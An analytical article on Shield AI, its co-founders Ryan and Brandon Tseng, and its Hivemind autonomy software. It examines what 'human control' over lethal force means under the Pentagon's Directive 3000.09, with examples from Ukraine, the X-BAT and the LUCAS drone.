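# Ryan Tseng and Shield AI on Autonomous Weapons and Human Control

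## Ryan Tseng, Shield AI and the meaning of human control

Ryan Tseng is an engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Shield AI, a US defense company, in 2015 and led it until May 2025. The company's central product is Hivemind, software that flies military aircraft and guides munitions without GPS or a radio link to an operator. Such software is relevant to a long dispute about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The United States has taken part in United Nations talks about these weapons since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), while US policy does not prohibit developing or using them. Defenders and critics of these weapons both speak of human control or human judgment, and it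 matters a great deal what a person must do, and when, for those words to be true.

### From wireless charging to Shield AI

Tseng holds an electrical engineering degree from the University of Florida and an MBA from MIT, according to his AIAA biography, *Ryan Tseng Chief Executive Officer, Co-Founder Shield AI*. Right after his first degree, he started WiPower, a wireless-charging company, which he sold to the chipmaker Qualcomm. He then ran Qualcomm's wireless-charging group for about four years. He told the rest of the story in a June 2025 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published it as *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025).

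By his last year at Qualcomm, Ryan had lost "the fire in the belly", and he took time off. His brother Brandon, a Navy SEAL, was applying to Harvard Business School and asked for help with the admissions interview. Some weeks later, Brandon proposed using self-driving car technology to protect service members and civilians. Ryan thought it was an amazing mission but "a dumb business". He told Brandon to ask a hundred strangers how real the problem was, and Brandon agreed on the condition that Ryan come too. Ryan was won over when he learned how SEALs cleared buildings, and that service members were dying because they couldn't see or hear what was on the other side of a doorway.

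Investors were harder to convince. Brandon Tseng (2026) recalled in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* that the brothers met 30 of them in August 2015 and all 30 declined. An investor finally offered $5 million on the condition that the company drop its military mission and go commercial. By then Ryan had persuaded a third founder, the autonomy engineer Andrew Reiter, to quit his job by assuring him that the money would come. Reiter said he would sooner go out of business attempting the mission than take the offer, and the founders refused it. Their next offer, for $800,000, came about a year later. The refusal is good evidence that they meant to do military work from the start, but we can infer little from it about weapons, since their first product, a quadcopter called Nova, scouted the insides of buildings.

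Shield AI (2025) announced in March that Gary Steele, a software executive who had run Splunk and Proofpoint, would become chief executive on May 13 and that Ryan would become president. Ryan explained that the company needed someone with "proven experience scaling technology organizations". He and Peter Levine, a board member, both told Mathews (2025), for *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, that the change was Ryan's idea.

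Both brothers are now called president. Shield AI's *Company Leaders* page lists Ryan as "President, Co-Founder & Chief Strategy Officer" and Brandon as "President & Co-Founder", so a news report that quotes "the president of Shield AI" may mean either man. According to Mathews, Ryan oversees corporate development and acquisitions, while Brandon works from Washington on growth, customers and investors. Steele still held the top post in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* that the company then had nearly 2,300 staff and had so far sold only to government end users.

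### What Hivemind does, and why jamming matters

Most drones of the Afghanistan era depended on GPS for their position and on a data link to send video and receive commands. An enemy can jam both. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a fairly crude transmitter can drown them out over a large area. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses both signals loses its position and its contact with the pilot. Shield AI learned this in Ukraine, where its first V-BATs, surveillance drones that take off vertically and fly for about 12 hours, were no use because they did not have Hivemind on board.

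Hivemind uses data from infrared cameras, radar and other sensors to build a model of its surroundings. It then navigates, plans routes, avoids threats and carries out the mission without remote control. The company calls it an AI pilot. Ryan told CSIS that the hard part is often just working out where the aircraft is. A camera can compare the ground below with a stored map, but that fails at night, under cloud and over the sea. Ryan estimated that there are about eight broad conditions and that a downward camera works in one of them. So engineers combine it with star cameras, radio signals, magnetometers and inertial sensors, which track motion from inside the aircraft.

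On the first attempt to fly the improved V-BAT in Ukraine in 2024, the aircraft lost GPS at an altitude of about two feet. The engineers had expected to lose it at 200 feet and had designed the aircraft to switch to another method of navigation there. The V-BAT flew some 60 kilometers in the wrong direction before the team found it circling and brought it down in a sunflower field. The engineers rewrote the software within 24 hours. The V-BAT then located a Russian air-defense system deep behind the front, and Ukrainian forces destroyed it. By June 2025, Ryan said, the aircraft had flown more than 170 sorties in the war, all entirely without GPS.

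In that strike, the V-BAT served as a spotter. It supplied coordinates and the Ukrainians fired a rocket at them, so people chose to attack, however the aircraft had navigated. This worked because enough of a link survived for the aircraft to report what it had found. If an armed drone lost its link completely, it could not send back a picture and wait for an answer. People could then control the strike only beforehand, by choosing the target or setting limits on place and time. The drone could also hold its fire, which would keep people in charge but let the enemy prevent the strike by cutting the link.

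Shield AI expects its drones to lose their link to the operator as a normal part of combat. The war in Ukraine forced the company to design for what Brandon Tseng called "zero dependency on connectivity". He also warned Taiwan against buying any system that needs an operator to maintain a live video or control link. A drone built this way can still use a link when one is available, so this requirement does not rule out human approval of each strike. But a weapon that could attack only after such approval would fail when the link was lost, which is the situation Shield AI designs for.

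### One drone, one missile launcher

The terms for human control are easiest to distinguish with an example. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target, is circling above a valley. A truck carrying a missile launcher is below it.

With a human in the loop, in the strict sense, the drone finds the launcher, transmits an image and attacks only after a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the drone finds the launcher and begins its dive by itself, while a person watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, the drone finds the launcher and strikes it without supervision.

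A second pair of terms comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, whose current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If an officer picks out a particular launcher from a reconnaissance photograph and sends the drone to destroy it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the drone does everything after launch on its own. Under the directive, such a weapon may track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. If the officer instead sends the drone to look for launchers and strike any it finds, the weapon is autonomous.

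The two vocabularies do not match exactly. The Congressional Research Service equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons. That is a fair approximation, but a semi-autonomous weapon need not have a human in the loop in the strict sense, since the officer with the photograph made a choice before launch and may approve nothing afterwards. Its primer also contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, whereas the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The machine has still selected the target even if a person can stop the dive.

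Now jam the link:

- The drone that needs approval for each strike does not attack, and the launcher survives.
- The drone sent against one chosen launcher can go ahead. A human selected the target, though perhaps an hour ago, and the truck may since have driven off.
- The supervised drone becomes an unsupervised one, because the order to stop cannot reach it, unless its designers have programmed it to break off when it loses contact.

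A promise that "a human is on the loop" is only as reliable as the radio link. How much a promise that a human selected the target means depends on how long ago and how precisely the person selected it.

Under the directive, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a general class or a model of tank or aircraft. A weapon ordered to destroy the three launchers in a convoy is therefore semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any launcher of that model within ten kilometers, the weapon is autonomous, although the drone, the software and the explosion might be identical.

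### Flying is not targeting

The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the sophistication of the technology. Hivemind has piloted an F-16 fighter, which takes considerable autonomy but does not in itself involve a decision to kill anyone. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, however independent they are, so a V-BAT on a reconnaissance flight falls outside it. A weapon may also count as fully autonomous without having anything like an AI pilot. Jim Carlson, then Shield AI's general counsel, pointed out that the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s could search for Soviet vessels and attack them, and was arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service.

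Carlson (2023) relied on this distinction in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* when he wrote that the company's focus was "not on automating lethality, but rather on resilience", meaning resilience to jamming. He described the work as primarily for reconnaissance. Ryan's early example fits that description. He told CSIS that the first quadcopters needed "autonomous decision making when you lose communications", referring to machines that had to find their own way through a concrete building.

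The distinction is sound, but it has become less useful to Shield AI since 2023. In June 2026 Ryan told Trimble, in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, that Ukraine now had Hivemind on a wide range of loitering attack munitions. Brandon Tseng said that more than 30 platforms have flown with the software, including Ukrainian one-way attack drones, and that about 90 percent of what the company builds carries over from one platform to the next. Reconnaissance aircraft and attack drones therefore share most of their software. Perception also can't be neatly divided into a flying part and a targeting part, because a program that recognizes a missile launcher in order to steer around it already does much of what it would need to do to hit one. Whether a particular munition is semi-autonomous or autonomous then depends on what its operators may tell it to attack, not on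 whether Hivemind is flying it.

### Who speaks for the company

Three men have made most of the public statements, and they have addressed different subjects. Brandon Tseng, who served seven years in the Navy, is the most explicit about lethal force. He called its use "100% a human decision" in a 2026 episode of the Masters of Scale podcast, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, and presented this as company policy. He also told the US Senate in a written statement that Shield AI builds its products in accordance with Directive 3000.09.

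Carlson, a former Marine attack helicopter pilot with more than 100 combat flights, wrote the 2023 essay quoted above, which is the company's fullest published argument on the ethics of autonomous weapons. He was still chief legal and information officer in April 2025, when the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) interviewed him. The company's leaders page now lists Michael Yang as chief legal officer and does not include Carlson, so the essay shows what Shield AI was willing to publish in 2023 but is weaker evidence of its thinking today.

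Ryan speaks mainly about capability, testing and speed. In November 2018, as chief executive, he gave an interview about trust, published by Shield AI (2018). The closest he came to discussing human control was to say that soldiers will not use the Nova drone unless they trust it when lives are at stake. In an interview at CSIS seven years later, Gregory Allen raised the old argument over whether AI belongs in warfare, then asked where the technology stood and where it should go. Ryan answered the question about the technology. He described the end state as "hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal", then moved on to the trouble with GPS. He also said that a good autonomy program must achieve performance and assurance and deliver both fast enough to matter, ideally with a new version of the software ready in 24 hours. He used "assurance" to mean that an aircraft should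 be airworthy and secure against cyberattack, and did not mention the choice of targets.

Ryan did not say in either interview who should authorize a strike. That does not imply disagreement, since interviewers tend to put the moral questions to the former SEAL. Ryan was chief executive when Carlson's essay appeared on the company's website, so he is answerable for it, although the words are Carlson's.

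## Where Shield AI places the human decision to use lethal force

Brandon Tseng made the company's clearest promise about lethal force in October 2024, in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024). He said he had made decisions about using lethal force as a SEAL, and added: "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision." He said this was the position of both Shield AI and the US military. MacColl described him as firmly opposed to fully autonomous weapons. When she asked what would happen if the military changed its mind, he called that "a crazy hypothetical" and said no one wanted it.

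In 2026 he told Masters of Scale that the rule was company policy, and that after a human makes the decision, the system helps to execute the "commander's intent", meaning the purpose and limits that a commander has set. He compared such systems to his Tesla, which will never start flying because nobody engineered it to. He said they will not take on lethal decisions themselves "if humans have not allowed them to do so". That condition weakens the promise considerably, because a person who allows a machine to pick its own targets has also made a decision. We therefore need to know what the person decides and how much is left to the machine.

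Shield AI does not seem to have published a policy on where a human must make the decision to use lethal force. Carlson's 2023 essay comes closest. It explains the Pentagon's rules and why he trusts them, but gives no company rule on which weapons Shield AI would refuse to build or what an operator must approve. In its published principles, Skydio, another American drone maker, promises to put no weapons on its drones and to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. A company that supplies attack drones could not make the first promise, but outsiders can at least check whether Skydio keeps it. They have to infer Shield AI's policy from interviews and products.

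### What Ryan means by "autonomous weapons"

Tseng talks about what the weapons can do. In June 2025, he described to CSIS an end state of "mass deployment" of AI across the whole arsenal. He expected large teams of machines to coordinate their attacks once engineers found a good substitute for GPS. He also thought Ukraine's drones were achieving too little for their numbers, in part because its forces lacked the information to find targets for them.

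A year later he told Trimble that jamming had reduced the kill probability of GPS-guided munitions to less than 5 percent, while "the best autonomous weapons right now" were above 75 percent. Kill probability is the chance that one munition destroys its target. An attacker needs an average of about 20 munitions to destroy a target at 5 percent, and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

"Autonomous" here most likely means that a weapon can navigate without GPS. The older munitions in his comparison failed because they lost their navigation signal, and engineers can fix that without changing who picks the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also links autonomous navigation in the same war to a rise in strike success from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Ukrainian forces could often use one or two drones per target instead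 of eight or nine.

Brandon gave a higher figure in May 2026, when he told Newdick that Ukrainian attack drones with the company's software had gone from one hit in ten to "10 out of 10" (*U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, 2026). The brothers may have had different weapons in mind, but a perfect record in combat is hard to believe, and Ryan's figure fits the CSIS range. Neither figure is evidence that anyone chose the targets well, because a weapon that reliably destroys what its operator aims at will do so even when the operator has chosen the wrong target.

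Ryan did not tell Trimble who picks the targets. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, a case study of trials with the European munitions maker Destinus, gives part of the answer. Hivemind flew the Hornet, a Destinus drone that stood in for future interceptors and cruise missiles. During one flight, a V-BAT sent the Hornet a new target location, and Hivemind planned a low route to it, accounting for threats that appeared on the way, without anyone editing the waypoints. The operator kept the decision to engage. In a later trial, the Hornet dived on command at a target an operator had designated, and a weapon used this way is semi-autonomous.

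Armor Harris, who runs Shield AI's aircraft division, gave a less clear account in July 2026. He said in Shephard Media's *Fifth-gen capability without the cost* that Hivemind had flown on one-way attack missions in Ukraine, and that it works with automatic recognition software "to select the targets" while a human on the loop monitors it. If Harris used "select" as the Pentagon does, he was describing an autonomous weapon. But he may only have meant that the software finds, in the camera image, a target that somebody had already chosen. So when Ryan or his colleagues say "autonomous weapons", we can't tell from the phrase whether a person picked the target.

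### The promise in four strikes

The promise is easiest to keep when the drone carries no weapon. In the 2024 strike on a Russian air-defense system, which Ryan thought was an SA-11 worth about $100 million, the V-BAT only spotted the target. According to Brandon, the aircraft sends back the same kind of video that officers in Afghanistan got from Predator drones. He told Masters of Scale that analysts there studied each mission for the risk to civilians, and that commanders called off 25 missions for every Hellfire missile they fired from a Predator. The ratio is his recollection, but it shows that in his war, the people making the decision looked at a particular building and had time to refuse.

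Suppose an officer sends a munition against one chosen launcher and then loses the link to jamming. Brandon told Newdick that a human always makes the moral decision and that the AI then helps to carry it out, as happens "once you decide to launch a cruise missile". That fits this strike well, because the officer had already decided to attack. Jamming only removes the chance to reconsider, and nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two. LUCAS, a propeller-driven American attack drone that is to carry Hivemind, has a range of roughly 500 miles and needs hours to fly that far. By the time it arrives, hours after the officer's decision, an ambulance may have stopped beside the launcher.

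Carlson proposed a weapon that strikes a given location "only if an enemy military vehicle is confirmed to be present" and otherwise aborts. Recognition software would do the confirming, so part of the decision would move to the machine. But an ordinary GPS-guided bomb would hit the same spot whatever was there. If an officer would have dropped that bomb anyway, the added condition can only prevent strikes, so even poor software might save lives.

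Such weapons become a problem if officers send them to places they would never have bombed without knowing what was there. If there were 100 crossroads, with a launcher at 10 of them and a civilian truck at each of the other 90, an officer who didn't know which was which would have no good reason to bomb them all. With Carlson's weapon, the officer might well send 100 munitions and rely on the software. If it mistook one truck in twenty for a launcher, four or five civilian trucks would be destroyed without anyone having looked at them. So whether the instruction acts as a safeguard or delegates the decision to the software depends on what the officer knew before launch.

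Brandon's vision of the future is the hardest to reconcile with the promise. "A single person could command and control a million drones," he told MacColl, and he saw no technological limit on how much one person could command. If each drone made one strike and the person spent ten seconds approving each, a million approvals would take about 116 days without sleep. Finishing in one day would leave less than a tenth of a second for each. The commander would therefore have to decide for groups. Approving a thousand groups of a thousand drones, at ten seconds per group, would take under three hours, but each decision would cover a thousand strikes. Brandon remembered commanders in Afghanistan calling off 25 missions for each missile fired. At that rate, a million strikes would require 26 million reviews.

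Drones commanded in groups need not be autonomous weapons, as long as the commander sends each group against one particular formation and not, say, against every air-defense launcher in a province. Many of the million drones might also be scouts, decoys or radio relays, and Brandon may have been thinking of a general, who commands a huge army without approving each shot. But a general's soldiers make their own decisions. A soldier can see that the man in the doorway is a farmer and hold fire. If drones replace the soldiers, that judgment falls either to a commander who has no time for it or to software. Brandon compared his vision to *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel about a boy who commands fleets in space. The comparison is unfortunate because the boy wipes out a species without deciding to, thinking he is playing a simulation.

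LUCAS is a smaller drone that costs about $35,000 and copies Iran's Shahed-136. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose Shield AI to put Hivemind on it, and the company planned a demonstration for that autumn in which one operator would command a swarm. In its announcement, Shield AI (2026) wrote that "Humans remain in control of strike decisions" and, in the next paragraph, that Hivemind enables platforms to "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". Both can be true if the independent decisions concern routes, obstacles and formations. However, Newdick pointed out that keeping a human in the loop at these distances requires satellite communications. Some of the drones carry small satellite terminals and can relay communications for the rest, but an enemy may be able to jam those too.

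### The Tomahawk example

Carlson and Brandon Tseng have both used the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile to argue that autonomous weapons are not new. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* (2023), Brandon repeated almost word for word Carlson's judgment that the missile was arguably the first fully autonomous weapon. He told the senators that people had been skeptical of it at first and that it was now "a generally trusted technology".

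This is hard to reconcile with what he told MacColl ten months later. A crew sent the missile into an area, and the missile's search determined which ship it attacked. If the launch counts as the human decision, the promise is compatible with fully autonomous weapons, which Brandon is supposed to oppose. Otherwise, he reassured the Senate with a weapon that broke the rule he now calls company policy.

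He probably regards the launch as the decision, which would explain why he compares AI weapons to cruise missiles. But cruise missiles differ in whether a person chooses the specific target. When a crew sends one to the coordinates of a bunker, someone has chosen what it will hit, but when they send one to hunt for ships, no one has. His evidence of trust is also weaker than it sounds. By his own account, the skeptics had wondered how the missile "would reach its target once fired". Their concern was guidance, and a missile with excellent guidance can still go after the wrong ship.

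### From scouting to attack

Carlson's July 2023 description of the work as primarily for reconnaissance omitted the company's work on fighter aircraft. Ryan told CSIS that the company had met its goals of flying an F-16 with an AI pilot by 2022 and staging a live dogfight between a human and an AI in 2023. The founders had planned from early on to move from quadcopters to "progressively more consequential aviation platforms", which they called climbing the aviation food chain. Five months after Carlson's essay, Brandon told the Senate that using an AI pilot for "kinetic strike" (attack with weapons) required "the utmost certainty and precision".

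Attack products then came quickly. Shield AI unveiled the X-BAT, an uncrewed combat jet, on October 22, 2025. Brandon told Newdick that by May 2026 the company had spent several months shipping hundreds of AI pilots for one-way attack drones to Ukraine. Some of these drones cost about $8,000 each, including roughly $1,000 for the AI pilot. LUCAS followed in the same month. In June, the company and Destinus announced Hivemind on the Hornet, which Trimble described as a drone interceptor, and planned to move the software to the Ruta cruise missile. In November, Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) that Hivemind had flown several of the US Air Force's new combat drones in formation and that the drones had practiced tactics for fighting other aircraft from beyond visual range.

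Reconnaissance is still a large part of Shield AI's business. In August 2026 Brandon Tseng complained that military intelligence gets too little attention compared with missiles and munitions, since "weapons only work if you know where to point them". But Shield AI also puts its software in attack drones, so it has to explain who chooses their targets.

### Weapons release on the X-BAT

Shield AI has been most specific about human control over lethal force when discussing the X-BAT, a jet designed to take off vertically, carry missiles for use against aircraft and surface targets, and operate without a crewed fighter nearby. In TWZ's *The Rise Of X-BAT*, an interview from October 2025, Tyler Rogoway asked Harris whether the company was preparing for a time when the military no longer required a person to approve each lethal action. Harris replied that Shield AI believes "a human should be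 on-the-loop for an offensive kill decision". Seven months later, Brandon told Newdick that a "human in the loop" was part of the decision. If the terms are used strictly, Harris's standard is weaker because it doesn't require a person's approval beforehand.

Harris then described a defensive mission. Operators assign the X-BAT a box of sky, perhaps near an aircraft carrier, and it will "take the shot for anything that comes in that box". He thought this uncontroversial and compared it to Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects Navy ships at close range. The comparison is limited because Phalanx is a last defense against something about to hit the ship, whereas a patrolling fighter could shoot down a crewed aircraft far away. Harris said the X-BAT would have equipment to identify friend or foe, which recognizes a friend by its coded reply. An aircraft that does not reply might be an enemy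 or an airliner with a broken transponder.

For an offensive mission, operators would tell the X-BAT to look for a target in a certain area. If it positively identified the target by two "phenomenologies", meaning two kinds of physical evidence such as radar and heat, it would have "the authorization to go prosecute that target". Harris mentioned no further approval. This resembles Carlson's conditional munition, but with a much larger search area. Whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether "this target" means one ship an officer has chosen or any ship of a certain class.

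Harris also said that if the X-BAT loses the communications links that operators use to assign tasks and receive its reports, it continues its mission under its last instructions and its rules of engagement. Those rules are the orders that define what it may attack. No human is then on the loop, and whether the jet may still fire depends on the rules, which Harris left to the "end user". Losing a link could affect more than one aircraft, because one operator is to control several X-BATs as a team, according to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026).

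Foreign customers make the policy harder to enforce. Brandon told Masters of Scale that about two-thirds of the previous year's revenue came from abroad, and that allies can choose not to share what happens on their missions. So Shield AI might never learn that a customer had let its aircraft attack without supervision.

Shield AI could still add a stricter rule that requires the X-BAT to hold its fire whenever it loses contact with its supervisor, but Harris did not say that it would. The company plans to begin vertical takeoff tests before the end of 2026 (Hunter, *Could The X-BAT Stealth Fighter Drone Change The Air Combat Game?*, 2026) and wants the jet ready for military operations in 2028 (Bloomberg Government, *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet*, 2025).

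## What Directive 3000.09 requires and how Shield AI relies on it

Shield AI has no published rule of its own, so the main limits on how its American customers use its weapons come from Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Department of Defense issued the current version in January 2023, replacing one from 2012. The directive binds Pentagon officials and commanders, but not the companies that supply them or the foreign forces that buy the same weapons. Brandon Tseng has nevertheless tied Shield AI's commitment to it, so the value of that commitment depends a good deal on what the directive requires.

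### The standard of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not "appropriate". Officials can therefore decide that different levels are appropriate for an automatic gun on a ship and a drone over a city.

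Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must clearly show a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, and must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

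In the earlier example, the munition loses its radio link on the way to a missile launcher and can no longer get input from the operator. It has to break off if it has strayed out of its area or run out of time, but the directive allows it to carry on and attack while it stays within those limits. The same applies to an X-BAT that continues under its last instructions. Much therefore depends on how tightly the commander sets the limits, and the directive has no maximum for either time or area. An hour and one valley would comply, but so might a day and a whole province, if the commander intended that and the reviewers accepted it.

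### Reviews, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. By the fielding review, the military must also have demonstrated that the controls and training work.

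Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the policy does not cover the earlier stage of laboratory research and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Shield AI could therefore help the military try out autonomous targeting on a test range without either review. But a weapon counts as fielded once the military makes it available for operational use, even if people still call it a prototype.

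Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by firing at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

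These weapons must still meet the human judgment standard and pass their tests. The rules seem to apply as follows to the aircraft that carry Hivemind or are meant to carry it.

| Intended use | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|
| V-BAT on an unarmed scouting flight | No, the directive does not apply |
| LUCAS sent only against targets an operator has selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| LUCAS sent to hunt for any launcher in an area | Yes, both |
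| X-BAT shooting down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, under supervision | Probably not |
| X-BAT sent to attack any ship of a certain class | Yes, both |

The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for defending drones has no such limit. So the Pentagon could arguably treat an X-BAT as exempt if it shot down a threat to another X-BAT, however far from the fleet they were.

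Classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A LUCAS drone might be able to search for its own targets and still count as semi-autonomous if the military doesn't intend to use that ability. Commanders need approval to switch it to autonomous use later. A software supplier therefore has some influence, because it can prevent unapproved autonomous use by leaving the function out.

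The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers only the reviews, so the requirements for human judgment and testing remain. Congress has considered a provision, summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that would require the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

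### Is a human decision US policy?

Brandon told MacColl in 2024 that the military agreed with Shield AI that the use of lethal force is always a human decision. He was right if "decision" includes sending a weapon to destroy any launcher it finds in a valley. The directive requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A person is therefore responsible for sending the weapon, even if that person never learns which launcher it hit.

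He was wrong if he meant that a person must choose each target or approve each strike. The Pentagon has a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which it would have little need for if its policy forbade them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and called the revision "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons, but agreed that the revision had not radically changed it.

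Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Brandon may have made the same mistake, or he may have been using the looser sense of "decision".

American practice may be stricter than the policy, but outsiders can't easily check. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Even a rule requiring approval of every strike might give people less control than it appears to. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI identifies and recommends the targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,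 critics warn*).

### What the company's pledge adds

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Brandon Tseng quoted the directive's standard and wrote that the Pentagon expects all its suppliers to comply. He added that, for a company devoted to national security, "we do not see any other option and we operate and build accordingly". It is good that he said so publicly, but any contractor could say the same, since the Pentagon is not supposed to field a weapon that fails the standard.

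Most of the directive's duties also fall to the military, which trains the operators, writes the doctrine and arranges the legal reviews. Shield AI can build the controls, the limits on time and area, and the ability to break off an attack, and it can supply evidence that they work, but the customer decides how large the area will be.

The pledge would go beyond the directive if Shield AI refused to build weapons that the directive allows. Read strictly, Brandon's pledge would require the company to turn down a munition that hunts for launchers by itself, even if all the reviewers had approved it. He has not said that the company would do so. Read more loosely, the pledge commits the company only to complying with the directive.

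A pledge to comply with the directive also changes whenever the directive does. A deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version, and a successor can sign a different one. Brandon dismissed MacColl's question about such a change, so we don't know whether Shield AI would follow the new version.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) mentions the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. They clashed because Anthropic would not let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had set its own limit and kept to it when the Pentagon objected, whereas Brandon's Senate statement commits Shield AI only to its customer's limit.

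There are reasonable arguments for Brandon's approach. Voters can't remove the head of a software company, and a commander whose weapons came with a dozen suppliers' private rules might not know what those rules would prevent the weapons from doing in battle. But if the government should set the rule, Shield AI can't promise that lethal force will "always" be a human decision.

### Ryan's case for speed

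Ryan wants autonomy programs to combine performance and assurance with speed, but his 24-hour target is far from American practice. He told CSIS that changing flight software in some US programs can take most of a year. He attributed this to where officials had set the "risk rheostat", meaning how much risk they will accept. He granted that crashing an airplane is a very big deal, and that Ukraine, under attack, had good reason to accept more risk. But he worried that nobody he knew of in the industry was truly practicing 24- or 48-hour releases, and he doubted that the United States could suddenly learn to do it in a war.

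The V-BAT that flew 60 kilometers the wrong way in Ukraine is his best evidence. Ukrainian information had led the engineers to expect jamming only from 200 feet up, and the aircraft would probably have passed again in more tests at home based on the same information. If the one-day repair had needed a year of paperwork, the V-BAT would have missed the missions that followed. Slow approval can also be dangerous, because a weapon with a known fault stays in service until someone approves the repair.

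Others share his concern about speed. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on improving weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. Parts of the directive also support Ryan. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Testers are to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and the directive sets no minimum time for testing a change.

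The tests themselves may be hard to fit into 24 hours. After a weapon's initial operational testing, engineers must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing director can order extra tests for each new operating state, roughly a new condition the system can be in. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need testing again. The V-BAT repair may well have been a change of this kind, since the aircraft had to stop relying on GPS for the first 200 feet. The directive did not apply to an unarmed aircraft in Ukrainian service, but the same repair to an American munition might have required a full retest.

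Some of the evidence also takes time to collect. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a fault, testers can be 95 percent confident that its fault rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 such trials. A simulator could run those overnight. But if its programmers assumed that GPS would last until 200 feet, every simulated V-BAT would have flown in the right direction. Real flights test such assumptions, but there are far fewer of them. Even if the roughly 170 sorties Ryan counted had all been flawless, they would show only that the fault rate was below about 1.8 percent. If the software changed every day, no single version would fly 170 times.

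Targeting errors are harder to notice than navigation errors. When an aircraft flies off in the wrong direction, people can see the error and chase the aircraft across the fields. If a munition mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher and destroys it beyond the reach of any video link, its makers may record a success. Ryan told CSIS that Ukrainian forces often didn't know what effect their drones had had. Engineers can't correct a mistake within a day if nobody has reported it to them.

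So the case for a 24-hour cycle is strong for navigation and much weaker for target recognition. The directive partly allows for this difference. An autonomous weapon needs both reviews again if new software, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what the senior officials approved, and the officials are unlikely to finish those reviews in a day. A smaller change needs only "appropriate" testing, which a well-prepared team might finish in a few hours. Ryan could get most of the speed he wants under these rules if Shield AI kept its navigation software separate enough from target recognition that a change to one would not affect the other.

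### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum broadly aims to speed up the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, in part by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

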